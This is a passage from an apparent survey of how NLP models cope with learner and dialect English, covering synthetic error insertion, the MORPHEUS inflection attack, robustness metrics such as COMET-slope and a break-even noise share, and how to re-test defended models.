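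They also checked the synthetic test by having speakers of Indian English correct or remove the changes they found ungrammatical. RoBERTa scored 77.7 on the corrected questions and 76.1 on the automatic ones. These scores were 4.1 and 5.7 points below its score on Standard American English, so the automatic test overstated the drop by more than a third. The corrected questions still began as the program's output, and speakers writing their own questions might use fewer of the features, or different ones.

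These rules don't change vocabulary, so a Singlish sentence from Multi-VALUE contains Singlish grammar but none of the dialect's own words. Lee and colleagues criticise rule-based conversion for this and for the labour of writing each rule, and they use a language model instead. For each feature, the model checks whether it can be applied to the sentence, then follows written instructions to apply it. A second model checks that the change preserves the meaning, and the program discards any change that fails.

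For learner English, the model also replaces difficult words before it adds any errors. It leaves up to 15% of the words above the learner's level, because real learners' texts contain some too. "Its ratification would require 226 votes" might become "Its approval would need 226 vote". This resembles a beginner's sentence more than the rule-based version does, but a lower score could come from either the missing *s* or the change from *ratification* to *approval*. The method also drops questions that it can't simplify, such as some on professional law, though learners may well want to ask them.

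### Sentences that learners wrote

The most realistic test uses sentences written by real learners and corrected by people. *JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) contains 1,511 sentences that learners wrote for the TOEFL, an English exam, each with four corrections by crowd workers in the United States. The workers could rephrase sentences as well as fix errors. For example, one learner wrote "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it", and the fluent correction changes "drag to buy it" to "compelled to buy it".

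No single correction of a sentence counts as the correct one. For 36% of the sentences, at least two workers wrote the same correction, but on average two corrections of one sentence differed from each other by more characters than a correction differed from the original. Napoles and colleagues inspected 100 corrections and found that 10% still contained a grammatical error and 23% sounded awkward.

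Anastasopoulos and colleagues hired two professional translators to translate the collection's learner sentences into Spanish. The translators saw only the erroneous originals and were told to write fluent Spanish without reproducing the mistakes. A system translates both the original and the corrected sentences, and BLEU compares each output with the same Spanish reference. On the test half, the system trained on clean data scored 28.6 on average for the corrected sentences and 26.2 for the originals, a loss of 2.4 points (the paper's text gives 3.1, which doesn't match its scores). The loss on the other half was 1.3 points.

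These losses are no larger than those from a single inserted error, although the learners' sentences contain more errors. The test may understate the damage because the translators had to guess what the garbled sentences meant, and their guesses may sometimes differ from those of the crowd workers. When they differ, a good translation of the corrected sentence also loses points.

Anastasopoulos (2019), in *An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT*, used a method that needs no reference translations. He fed the erroneous and corrected versions of each sentence to the English–German system that had won a major competition in 2018, and counted how often the two German outputs were identical. This allowed him to use about 218,500 sentences from six collections, mostly by learners. The outputs matched for only 17.6% of the sentences. The rate was 32% for sentences with one error, 13%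 for those with two and 6% for those with three.

To compare kinds of error, he looked at sentences that contained only one. The share of identical translations differed widely:

| Easiest to translate | Identical output | Hardest to translate | Identical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misformed verb ending (*danceing*) | 22% | Wrong conjunction | 3% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 22% | Unclassified errors | 5% |
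| Capital letters and spacing | 19% | Wrong noun | 6% |
| Wrong verb form | 17% | Wrong adverb | 7% |
| Word order | 17% | Wrong verb | 7% |

No error type reaches the 32% for single-error sentences as a whole, so the two sets of figures must have different bases, and the table is more useful as a ranking than as a set of rates. Wrong words hurt translation most, and wrong forms of the right word hurt it least. One reason is that the system's tokeniser split *danceing* into *dance* + *ing* and *dancing* into *danc* + *ing*, so the ending was the same token in both. A sentence with a wrong noun or conjunction may be fluent but mean something else, and Anastasopoulos notes that one might not want a translation system to change it.

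Agreement errors did little harm in both the Spanish translation study, which used inserted errors, and the German one, which used real errors. That makes sense, because the system can work out the verb form in the target language from the subject.

Anastasopoulos's measure requires identical output, so it counts a switch between the German words *möchte* and *will* as a failure even though both can translate a wish. It therefore mixes harmless variation with real mistakes. It does show how far an error's effects can reach. Changes caused by a single error typically fell within about five words on either side of the correction's position. In one example, a misspelled word near the end of a sentence altered a German word six positions earlier.

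He tested one system on one language pair, so the ranking may not hold for others. Outputs matched less often for beginners' sentences (18%, with 3.4 corrections needed on average) than for advanced learners' sentences (29%, with 1.8 corrections). The figures for native speakers' essays were the same as for advanced learners.

### Control against realism

When a program inserts an error, the experimenter knows its type and position, has the clean sentence for comparison, and can raise the error rate until the system fails. This let researchers find that a wrong noun number harms performance more than a wrong article. Real errors are unlabelled and occur in combination. One JFLEG sentence about football ends "as many conch wanna term work", which a worker corrected to "many coaches wanted teamwork". No program that inserts one error per sentence would produce this, and Anastasopoulos's figures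 for one, two and three errors suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the combination.

Inserted errors are also usually too frequent. Peters and Martins cite an estimate that 2.18% of the English words in a test set of Reddit posts are misspelled. The lowest rate in their experiments was more than four times as high. In a collection of English social media posts, mainly from Twitter, annotators had rewritten 6.9% of the words, including abbreviations as well as errors.

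Error rates for learners are less certain. Anastasopoulos and colleagues put the share of erroneous words in JFLEG at 3.5% to 5%, but Anastasopoulos later counted 3.8 corrections per sentence there. JFLEG sentences average 94 characters, or roughly 17 words, so this would be more than one correction for every five words, although some only improve the style. A rate of 10% or 20% may therefore be reasonable for a weak writer but far too high for the average Reddit user.

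The ideal test would combine a real sentence containing errors, a clean version and a good translation. Peters and Martins looked for such a collection of social media text and found none. JFLEG with its Spanish translations comes close for learner English, but it has only about 750 sentences in each half and one target language. Rules can generate millions of sentences with errors, but with less variety than people produce. *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation* (Bremerman, Ren and May, 2022) found that programmed changes gave a translation model some but not all of the benefit of human-written variants.

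Most of these methods also place errors without regard to the model under test, so they measure the average drop in performance and can miss the error that would cause the largest drop. MORPHEUS, a program that alters only inflections, searches for that error by trying alternatives on the model.

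## Searching for the inflections that harm a model most

Tan, Joty and colleagues built MORPHEUS (*It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*, 2020) because second-language and dialect speakers often inflect words differently from Standard English, and models trained only on Standard English might work poorly for them. MORPHEUS produces adversarial examples, which are altered inputs chosen because they make a particular model fail.

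A question-answering model given a passage of text answered the test question "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" with "2018". After MORPHEUS changed the question to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", the model replied that the passage contained no answer.

### The search step by step

A model's loss is a number that measures how far its output is from the correct answer. Training adjusts the model to make the loss small. MORPHEUS leaves the model alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$ and a model $f$, it looks for

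$$x' = \underset{x_c}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\ \mathcal{L}(y, f(x_c)),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $x_c$ stands for any version of $x$ with altered inflections.

Even a short question has too many versions to try them all. *Is* has eight forms (*be, am, is, are, was, were, been, being*), *team* has two, and *suspended*, *scheduled* and *return* have four each if the program treats all three as verbs. That makes 1,024 possible questions. MORPHEUS therefore works greedily, one word at a time:

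1. Split the sentence into words and label each word's part of speech.
2. At the first noun, verb or adjective, find the base form and generate the other forms that have the same part of speech.
3. Put each form into the sentence, run the model and measure the loss. Keep the form with the highest loss, or the original word if no other form raises it.
4. Go on to the next noun, verb or adjective with the earlier changes still in place. Stop as soon as the model scores zero on the sentence.
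5. If the model has not failed by the end, repeat the search on the reversed sentence.

In the example, the search starts with *is* and replaces it with *are*. *Suspended* and *team* stay the same, so no other form of either word raised the loss. *Scheduled* then becomes *schedule*, and *return* becomes *returned*. If the model failed on this first pass, the first two changes weren't enough to cause the failure, because the search would have stopped there. One pass tries at most 17 alternative forms, while an exhaustive search would try 1,023 combinations.

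The search makes a second pass from the other end because an early choice can rule out a better combination later. For example, *are* may do the most damage while the rest of the question is intact, but another form of *be* might have done more alongside *returned*. Reversing the order changes which choices come early, though it still doesn't guarantee finding the worst combination.

The part-of-speech rule protects the meaning. In "There's a jumping duck", *duck* is a noun, so MORPHEUS may write *ducks* but not *ducked*. When Tan and colleagues dropped the rule, the models lost about another 10% of their original score. They attributed this to changes in the meaning of the questions, which also changed the correct answers.

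They also tried choosing the worst form of each word independently, which allows a computer to test all the words at once. This did less damage in question answering, where one model's score fell to 74.4 instead of 69.5, but almost as much in translation, where BLEU fell to 20.9 instead of 20.6.

MORPHEUS needs only a model's outputs, not its parameters. If the loss is unavailable, another score can replace it, and Tan and colleagues used BLEU for translation. The substitute has to respond to small changes. F1 works badly for question answering because it usually stays at 1 until the answer suddenly changes, so it doesn't show which altered form has brought the model closer to failing.

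### Scores before and after the search

The question-answering tests used SQuAD, a collection of questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. In version 1.1, every question has an answer in its passage. Version 2.0 adds 50,000 questions that the model has to recognise as unanswerable from the passage.

Tan and colleagues tested BiDAF, an older reading-comprehension network, with two kinds of word representation. GloVe gives a word the same representation everywhere, while ELMo's depends on the sentence. SpanBERT is a variant of BERT trained to predict whole stretches of missing text. For English-to-French translation, they tested a convolutional network, ConvS2S, and a large Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on 3,003 news sentences.

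As a baseline they gave every noun, verb and adjective a random form, without consulting the model.

| Model (version of SQuAD used in training) | Clean | Random inflection | MORPHEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answerable questions (F1)** | | | |
| GloVe-BiDAF (1.1) | 78.7 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ELMo-BiDAF (1.1) | 80.9 | 76.8 | 62.2 |
| BERT (1.1) | 93.1 | 90.9 | 82.8 |
| SpanBERT (1.1) | 91.9 | 91.6 | 82.9 |
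| BERT (2.0) | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| SpanBERT (2.0) | 88.5 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
| **English to French (BLEU)** | | | |
| ConvS2S | 40.83 | 27.72 | 17.31 |
| Transformer-big | 43.16 | 30.41 | 20.57 |

Transformer-big lost 52% of its BLEU score (the paper reports 56.25%, which doesn't match its own figures), and ConvS2S lost 58%. Random inflection, with no search, lowered each system's score by about 13 points, more than half of the total loss. In question answering, random inflection accounted for at most 30% of the loss. One reason may be that a translation has to render every altered noun and verb, whereas the answer to a question often stays the same.

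Among the models trained on version 1.1, the BERT variants lost about 10% of their score and the BiDAF variants lost 23% to 31%. Tan and colleagues suggest that pre-training on large amounts of text had exposed BERT to inflected forms in more varied contexts. They also suggest that training BERT to guess randomly hidden words may have made it less dependent on any single word.

The inflections that MORPHEUS chose for version 2.0 also differed from those in the original questions, most of all for singular and plural nouns and *-ing* forms. Plural nouns and *-ing* forms are uncommon in the original questions, and Tan and colleagues conjecture that the search finds contexts in which those forms rarely appeared in training.

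### The "no answer" bias

Models trained on version 2.0 were much more fragile than the same models trained on version 1.1. On answerable questions, BERT lost 29% of its score compared with 11%, and SpanBERT lost 22% compared with 10%. After an unusual inflection, the models trained on version 2.0 tended to reply that the passage had no answer, as in the question about the suspended team.

The bias is less visible in the score on the full version 2.0 test, where BERT lost 17.5% and SpanBERT 16.5%, because a model that replies "no answer" too readily still gets the unanswerable questions right.

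A model trained on version 1.1 always has to choose part of the passage as its answer. When an odd inflection slightly shifts its internal representation of the question, the nearest answer is often still the right one. Tan and colleagues think that a model trained on version 2.0 also learns a "no answer" region that fills the space between the possible answers, so a small shift is enough to reach it, but they didn't test this explanation. The finding matters in practice because version 2.0 is closer to real use, where people do ask questions that a document can't answer.

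Changed inflections can also make a model give a wrong answer. MORPHEUS turned "Who upon arriving gave the original viking settlers a common identity?" into "Who upon arrive give the original viking settler a common identities?", and the model's answer changed from "Rollo" to "almost no foreign settlers".

### Translations that ignore or copy the source

Some of the translation failures are much worse than a wrong tense. In a news sentence about Israeli warplanes striking a Syrian port, MORPHEUS changed *struck* to *strikes* and *Fox News* to *Foxes News*. Transformer-big had translated the original properly, but its translation of the altered sentence was about the French president Nicolas Sarkozy travelling to the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

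In other cases the system returned the English sentence untranslated. It translated "Intersex children pose ethical dilemma" into French but copied "Intersex child posing ethical dilemma" unchanged. Such copies made up 1.4% of the test set for Transformer-big, or about 42 sentences, and 3% for ConvS2S. Tan and colleagues think this probably happened because both systems used one BPE vocabulary for English and French, which allowed them to output English pieces.

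The kind of failure depends partly on the score that guides the search. Tan and colleagues also ran MORPHEUS with chrF, which resembles BLEU but compares runs of characters instead of words. The overall damage was similar, but the search found more sentences that made the model produce irrelevant output about Sarkozy.

### Transfer to other models

If the altered sentences were simply hard to understand, examples found for one model should also make other models fail. Tan and colleagues tested this by giving each question-answering model the examples that MORPHEUS had found for a different model. The table shows how many F1 points each model lost on answerable questions.

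| Model tested | Random inflection | Found for GloVe-BiDAF | Found for BERT (1.1) | Found for SpanBERT (1.1) | Found for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe-BiDAF | 4.7 | – | 7.3 | 7.3 | 24.7 |
| BERT (1.1) | 2.2 | 3.5 | – | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| SpanBERT (1.1) | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | – | 9.0 |
| BERT (2.0) | 7.1 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 11.1 | 23.7 |
| SpanBERT (2.0) | 3.6 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 19.1 |

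Examples found by searching on one model always harmed other models more than random inflection did, so part of the difficulty is common to all the models. But they did only 13% to 56% as much damage as examples found by searching on the model itself. Much of what MORPHEUS finds is therefore specific to one model, and a fixed set of its sentences would overstate the robustness of any model it was not made for.

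### Whether anyone would write these sentences

Tan and colleagues presented the altered sentences as plausible for dialect speakers and learners, and tested this with human raters. They randomly sampled 130 adversarial examples from the SQuAD questions and 130 from the news sentences, using only examples that had lowered the model's score by more than 50 F1 points or 15 BLEU points. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, judged who could have written each sentence. Tan and colleagues repeated the exercise with only native US English speakers as raters.

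| Could have been written by | Questions, US natives | Questions, any workers | News, US natives | News, any workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A native speaker | 11.6% | 22.8% | 25.6% | 32.6% |
| An experienced L2 speaker | 42.8% | 53.6% | 42.3% | 52.8% |
| A beginner | 31.8% | 17.2% | 23.3% | 10.3% |
| No human | 13.8% | 6.4% | 8.7% | 4.4% |

The paper's headline figure, that people found about 95% of the examples plausible, comes from the unrestricted group. US natives rejected about twice as many examples as that group did. Tan and colleagues suggest that non-native speakers recognise errors typical of their own first language and are more forgiving of others. Non-native speakers may therefore be better judges of what learners write but also less certain of what is wrong.

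The ratings are also rather lenient. The workers saw the original sentence alongside the altered one, and the answer options were designed to remind them that learners exist. "A beginner" is an easy answer to choose because someone who has just started learning English could write almost anything, and US natives chose it for nearly a third of the questions. The fact that a learner could write a sentence is weak evidence that learners often write such sentences.

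Meaning was better preserved. US natives thought it at least somewhat likely that the two versions meant the same for 84% of the questions and 89% of the news sentences, compared with 93% and 94% for the unrestricted group.

Changes from *is* or *are* to *am* or *been* accounted for 48% of the implausible examples. The version of MORPHEUS in TextAttack, a software library of published attacks, avoids this problem because it never alters stopwords, which are very common words such as *is* and *the*. It also never changes the same word twice. However, it couldn't have changed *is* to *are* in the question about the suspended team, so its scores aren't interchangeable with the original program's.

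Tan and colleagues acknowledge that MORPHEUS finds the errors that most harm the model under test, rather than those L2 speakers actually make. Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) measured how much this matters in *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*. They took eight kinds of error from the Singapore student essays, including articles, prepositions, verb forms and word choice, and inserted them into clean test sentences in two ways. One program sampled errors at the frequencies found in the essays. The other searched for errors that would change the model's prediction, changing at most 15% of the words.

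The sampled errors altered 13% to 15% of the words and changed between 2% and 10% of predictions. The searched errors altered only about 9% of the words but changed 29% of predictions on average. A model's score under attack is therefore a poor estimate of how well it would work for a typical learner, though it does show how badly it might work for an unlucky one.

Yin and colleagues also compared search methods for attacking a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. A greedy search changed 34% of the model's predictions, while a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates altered sentences, changed 59%. A greedy search such as MORPHEUS can therefore miss much of the possible damage. However, these attacks could also replace words with synonyms, some of which may have changed the review's meaning.

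### Languages with more inflection

MORPHEUS usually has fewer than five forms to choose from for each English word. Jayanthi and Pratapa (2021), in *A Study of Morphological Robustness of Neural Machine Translation*, extended the attack to translation into English from 11 languages, including Russian, Turkish, Hebrew and Georgian. They took the word forms from UniMorph, a collection of inflection dictionaries, and from a tool trained on it that can inflect words missing from the dictionaries.

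They also replaced the greedy search with a random one, which makes 50 altered copies of a sentence, choosing a random form for each word it can inflect, and keeps the copy whose translation has the lowest chrF score. The model can translate all the copies together, which cuts the running time by a factor of almost 20.

Two strong ready-made systems lost a lot of quality. BLEU fell from 38.3 to 18.5 for Russian and from 48.4 to 33.4 for German. Jayanthi and Pratapa then trained smaller systems on translated TED talks, with these results for eight of the languages:

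| Source language | Training sentences | BLEU, clean | BLEU, attacked | Noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 211,000 | 40.1 | 33.9 | 1.56 |
| Russian | 208,000 | 25.6 | 11.7 | 1.03 |
| Turkish | 182,000 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 1.43 |
| German | 168,000 | 34.2 | 31.3 | 1.82 |
| Ukrainian | 108,000 | 25.8 | 25.7 | 2.96 |
| Czech | 103,000 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 2.11 |
| Swedish | 56,000 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 3.48 |
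| Estonian | 10,000 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 4.72 |

Russian and Ukrainian are closely related and both heavily inflected, but Russian lost 54% of its BLEU score and Ukrainian lost 1%. This was because the program changed far more words in Russian, with a median of five per sentence. The next highest median was one, for Turkish. Jayanthi and Pratapa concluded that the fall in BLEU followed the number of changes, which depended on the size of the dictionaries and not on how inflected the language was. The BLEU columns therefore can't be used to rank the languages by difficulty.

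The noise ratio corrects for this by dividing the change in the translation by the change in the source:

$$\mathrm{NR} = \frac{100 - \mathrm{BLEU}(t, \tilde t)}{100 - \mathrm{BLEU}(s, \tilde s)}$$

Here $s$ and $\tilde s$ are the original and altered source sentences, and $t$ and $\tilde t$ are their translations. A value near 1 means the translation changed about as much as the source. Russian has the largest fall in BLEU but the best ratio, and systems with more training data tend to have better ratios. But the ratio measures only the size of a change, so a wrong translation and a faithful one can score the same.

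The part-of-speech rule gives less protection in these languages. Russian noun endings mark who does what, so changing two endings can swap the roles. *Trener polnostyu podderzhal igroka* means "The coach fully supported the player". The attack turned it into *Trenera polnostyu podderzhal igrok*, and the system translated this as "The coach was fully supported by the player". This is a correct translation of the altered sentence, but the test counts it as damage because the reference translation is still based on the original sentence.

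Jayanthi and Pratapa then tested sentences written by real learners of German and Russian. They corrected every error except those of inflection, translated the results, and compared these translations with the same system's translations of the fully corrected sentences. The BLEU score between the two sets of translations was 89.6 for German and 85.8 for Russian, where 100 would mean identical output. In the examples they examined, most of the remaining differences were justified by the changed source. These scores cannot be compared directly with those from the attack, which used human references, but they suggest that real inflection errors affect a good translation system only slightly.

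### Later uses of the attack

In *Mind Your Inflections!*, Tan and colleagues used MORPHEUS to test their encoding of base forms and inflections as separate symbols. Under MORPHEUS's attack, BERT without that encoding fell from 83.4% to 58.7% accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and an English–German translation system without it fell from 29.1 to 14.7 BLEU.

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, ran MORPHEUS on OPUS-MT and three multilingual translation models, NLLB, M2M100 and mBART. The systems translated European Parliament speeches from English into four languages and from French into Spanish. Without retraining, they lost between 2.6 and 5.1 COMET points. NLLB lost the least in four of the five directions.

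Inserting a single article, preposition or noun-number error lowered the same systems' scores by 0.3 to 3.0 points. MORPHEUS can change several words in a sentence, so a larger loss is unsurprising. The comparison is also rough because the two experiments have different clean scores, with a gap of more than 11 points for NLLB from English to German. These losses also can't be compared with the halved BLEU scores of 2020, since the two scores measure different things.

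## Scoring robustness against accuracy on clean text

The same test can make a model look robust or fragile, depending on how researchers measure the drop in its score. Most measures compare a model's score on altered text with its score on clean text. They are useful for measuring how sensitive a model is to errors, but they can be misleading for choosing which model to use.

### Relative decrease and the robustness ratio

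The simplest measure is the number of points lost. Tan and colleagues also reported the relative decrease, which is the loss as a share of the original score:

$$d_r = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\text{perturbed}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clean}}}$$

For their convolutional translation system, which lost 23.5 BLEU points under MORPHEUS's attack, the relative decrease was 57.6%.

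Niu and colleagues divide the score on perturbed text by the score on the clean original. This robustness ratio equals $1 - d_r$, so the convolutional system's ratio is 0.42. A ratio of 1 means the errors leave the score unchanged, but the ratio can exceed 1. When Zhao and colleagues put typos in a tenth of the words, the average score of Google's Gemma models on English rose from 56.4 to 57.5, presumably by chance.

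A comparison of models' robustness can depend on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the score on clean text. Zhao and colleagues compared Gemma models of three sizes at the same typo rate and reported that the smallest lost 9.9% of its score and the largest 3.7%, so the largest looks much more robust. In points, the two losses are almost equal, about 2.4 for the smallest (from 23.8) and 2.3 for the largest (from 61.4).

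Division also assumes that a worthless output scores zero, which is not true of COMET. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, scored files of empty lines as if they were translations. The empty files averaged 0.34 to 0.39, depending on the language pair, while a real system scored 0.80 to 0.86. A system that stopped producing output would therefore keep 40% to 47% of its COMET score. BLEU is safer here because an empty translation shares no words with the reference and so scores zero.

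### Consistency without reference translations

Both measures need a correct answer to score against. For a new kind of text, such as customer messages, there may be no reference translations. Niu and colleagues therefore also measured consistency, the similarity between a system's translation of the clean sentence and its translation of the perturbed one. They computed BLEU twice, with each translation in turn as the reference, and took the harmonic mean, because BLEU gives different results when the two translations are swapped.

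Consistency was always lower than the robustness ratio in their tests, since a translation can change its wording and still be good. The two measures had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 within each language pair but matched less closely between pairs. On misspelled text, the BPE systems for English to German and English to Finnish had nearly the same robustness ratio, 74.0% and 74.4%, but their consistency was 60.6 and 52.8. Consistency also does not measure quality, because a system that produced the same sentence for every input would be perfectly consistent.

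Niu and colleagues limited their conclusion to the class of models they tested, which were all Transformers of the same size. Peters and Martins compared more varied systems on social media posts that annotators had cleaned up, and used three measures that need no reference. Two of them treat the translation of the cleaned post as the reference and score the translation of the original post against it, with BLEU or with COMET. The third uses a version of COMET that judges a translation from the source alone. It rates both translations against the cleaned post and subtracts one rating from the other. The results for German to English were:

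| System | Similarity (BLEU) | Similarity (COMET) | Estimated quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 75.4 | 88.4 | 4.0 |
| NLLB | 75.8 | 87.5 | 2.7 |
| Tower | 74.6 | 89.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 1.3 |

By BLEU similarity, Tower is the least robust of the four, but it lost only about half as much estimated quality as OPUS. It probably more often rephrased its translations without making them worse. Consistency of wording is therefore a reasonable proxy for quality when comparing versions of one system, but a poor one when comparing a language model with a conventional translation system.

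### COMET-slope

A ratio or a point loss describes only one noise level. When Niu and colleagues raised the share of misspelled words from 5% to 20%, the models kept the same ranking but the gaps between them widened, so a ratio means little without the error rate.

Peters and Martins summarised the losses at all noise levels in one number, COMET-slope. They calculated how far COMET fell below the clean score at each level from 10% to 100%, and fitted a straight line through zero to these losses. The slope is the number of points a system would lose if every word contained an error, so closer to zero is better. They gave COMET the clean source sentence so that typos could affect the score only through the translation.

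These are the slopes for English to French with two letters swapped in each altered word. The last column is the slope multiplied by 2.18%, the estimated share of misspelled English words in a test set of Reddit posts.

| System | COMET, clean | COMET-slope | Points lost at 2.18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.0 | 1.5 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | −21.8 | 0.5 |
| Tower | 88.8 | −18.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | 0.1 |

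The scores on clean text differ by at most about one point, while the slopes differ by a factor of 16. At a realistic error rate, the scores differ by one to two points.

A straight line doesn't fit every system well. For English to German, OPUS has a clean score of 84.6 and a slope of −73.6, which would give it 11 points if every word were misspelled. But empty German translations averaged 33.5 in Zouhar and colleagues' test. Although the test sentences differ, the real curve probably falls steeply at first and then flattens out. If so, the slope overstates the loss at very high noise levels and understates it at low ones, so the 1.5 points in the table may be too few.

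### A better ratio on a worse system

Niu and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two translation systems. System A scores 40 BLEU on clean text and 38 on noisy text, while System B scores 37 on both. B has the higher ratio of noisy to clean score, 1.00 against 0.95, but A translates both kinds of text better, so A is the better choice for any mixture of them.

Their own experiments gave a similar result. For English to Japanese, they trained one system on ordinary BPE segmentations and another on segmentations sampled from a unigram model, then changed the capitalisation of half the test sentences. The BPE system's score fell from 24.28 to 20.35, and the sampled system's from 22.63 to 19.99. The ratio of the score on the altered text to the score on the original is higher for the sampled system (88.3% against 83.8%), but the BPE system scored higher on both versions of the text.

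The same caution applies to losses in points. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests by purpose. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 1.3. Qwen2 would still be right on about 60% of the misspelled requests, so a model that loses only 1.3 points does better on them only if its clean accuracy is above about 61%. The test used 500 requests and one random set of typos, so the factor of nine is uncertain.

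### The break-even noise share

Choosing between an ordinary model and a more robust one is harder when the robust one is slightly worse on clean text. The better choice depends on how much of the text contains errors. Niu and colleagues did not calculate this, so what follows is an addition to their results.

Suppose the robust model scores $L$ points lower than the ordinary model on clean text and $G$ points higher on noisy text, and that a share $n$ of the inputs is noisy. Averaged over all inputs, the robust model's advantage is

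$$nG - (1-n)L,$$

which is positive when

$$n > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even noise share. If $L$ is zero or negative, the robust model loses nothing on clean text and scores higher overall with any amount of noise. If $G$ is negative, as it is for System B, and $L$ is positive, the robust model never scores higher.

For example, Niu and colleagues tested two English–French systems, one with ordinary BPE and the other with BPE-dropout, which randomly varies the segmentation of the training text. In the noisy test, each word had a 10% chance of being misspelled.

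| System | Clean BLEU | Misspelled BLEU | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 41.47 | 34.01 | 82.0% |
| BPE-dropout | 40.72 | 35.98 | 88.4% |

Here $L$ is 0.75 and $G$ is 1.97, so the break-even share is 0.75/2.72, or about 28%. BPE-dropout is the better choice if more than 28% of the text is as badly misspelled as the test set.

For *WaLLM*, Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025) ran a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp and found spelling errors in 9% of a sample of typed queries. A rate that far below 28% would favour ordinary BPE. But the chatbot had only 96 users, and 6% of them sent 80% of the queries, so the 9% mostly reflects a few people's typing.

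The share of noisy inputs is also hard to compare between sources, because a "noisy" query may contain one typo or ten. If the loss grows in proportion to the number of misspelled words, the threshold of 28% of text with one word in ten misspelled is equivalent to 2.8% of all words being misspelled. The estimate for Reddit posts is slightly lower, at 2.18%. The share of words that annotators rewrote in English social media posts is higher, at 6.9%, but it includes abbreviations.

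The threshold is only a rough guide, partly because the calculation is exact for accuracy, which is a plain average over test questions, but not for BLEU. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, explain that standard BLEU pools the matching words of all sentences before dividing, so long sentences count for more. In a simplified version, if 8 of 10 words match in one translation and 12 of 40 in another, the average of the two scores is 55% but the pooled score is 40%. The distortion is probably small when noisy and clean sentences have similar lengths, but it could matter if the noisy inputs are mostly short chat messages.

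The loss on clean text in the English–French example, 0.75 points, is also close to sampling error. Niu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test sentences and found that each score on clean text had a standard deviation of about 0.48. If the true loss were half a point smaller, the break-even share would be 11%, and if it were half a point larger, 39%. The same calculation for the seven other translation directions they tested gives break-even shares from 0% to 46%.

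The threshold also depends on the type of noise. For English–French, it falls to 18% when the noise is changed capitalisation instead of misspellings. On real Reddit posts, BPE-dropout scored slightly lower than BPE, so $G$ was negative and there was no break-even point.

Scores from a worst-case search should not go into the formula if the aim is to serve ordinary users. When Tan and colleagues gave BERT separate symbols for base forms and inflections, its clean accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 83.44% to 83.01%, but its accuracy under MORPHEUS rose from 58.70% to 76.11%. These figures give a break-even share of 2.4%, which makes the new encoding look worthwhile almost everywhere. But learners' wrong inflections do much less damage than those MORPHEUS finds, so $G$ would be smaller and the break-even share higher. If $G$ were 2 points instead of 17,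 for instance, the break-even share would be 18%.

### Attacking a defended model afresh

Researchers can test every system they compare on the same random typos, but they need to generate adversarial examples separately for each system, because many of these examples are specific to the model they were generated against. A defence that changes the model may make the old examples harmless while leaving it just as vulnerable to new ones.

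Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, showed how large this effect can be. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative and attacked them with TextFooler, a program that replaces words with synonyms until the prediction changes. They then retrained both models without adding any defence, changing only the random seed.

| Model | Clean accuracy | On the old examples | Attacked afresh |
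|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 92.0% | 5.7% | – |
| BERT, new seed | 91.1% | 45.4% | 3.5% |
| RoBERTa, original | 94.5% | 3.3% | – |
| RoBERTa, new seed | 94.3% | 41.6% | 5.8% |

Retraining appears to have raised BERT's accuracy by 40 points on attack examples made before the retraining, but accuracy did not improve under a fresh attack on the retrained model. Almost any defence that involves retraining would show a similar gain on a fixed set of examples, whether or not it worked. Some papers did not make clear which kind of test they had used, so Si and colleagues had to email the researchers to find out.

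Tan and colleagues trained their large translation Transformer further on sentences with altered inflections, then tested it on the old adversarial examples and under a fresh attack. After one pass through the new data, it scored 31.79 BLEU on the old examples and 31.43 under the fresh attack, compared with 20.57 before. After four passes, it scored slightly higher on the old examples, at 31.99, but lower under a fresh attack, at 30.82. Most of the improvement was therefore real, but testing only on the old examples would have missed that the model became easier to attack after the first pass.

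Rerunning the same attack program is sometimes not enough to test a defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends an adaptive attack, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the finished defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to existing attacks necessary but not sufficient, because the designers of those attacks tuned them against earlier defences.

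Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, give a simple example of a defence that only blocks the attack's search for damaging changes. They rescaled the output of a film-review classifier so that its confidence in every prediction was almost 100%. The predictions did not change, and clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%, but accuracy under an attack that alters letters rose from 20% to 66%. The attack keeps changes that lower the model's confidence, so when confidence barely moves, it can't select promising changes.

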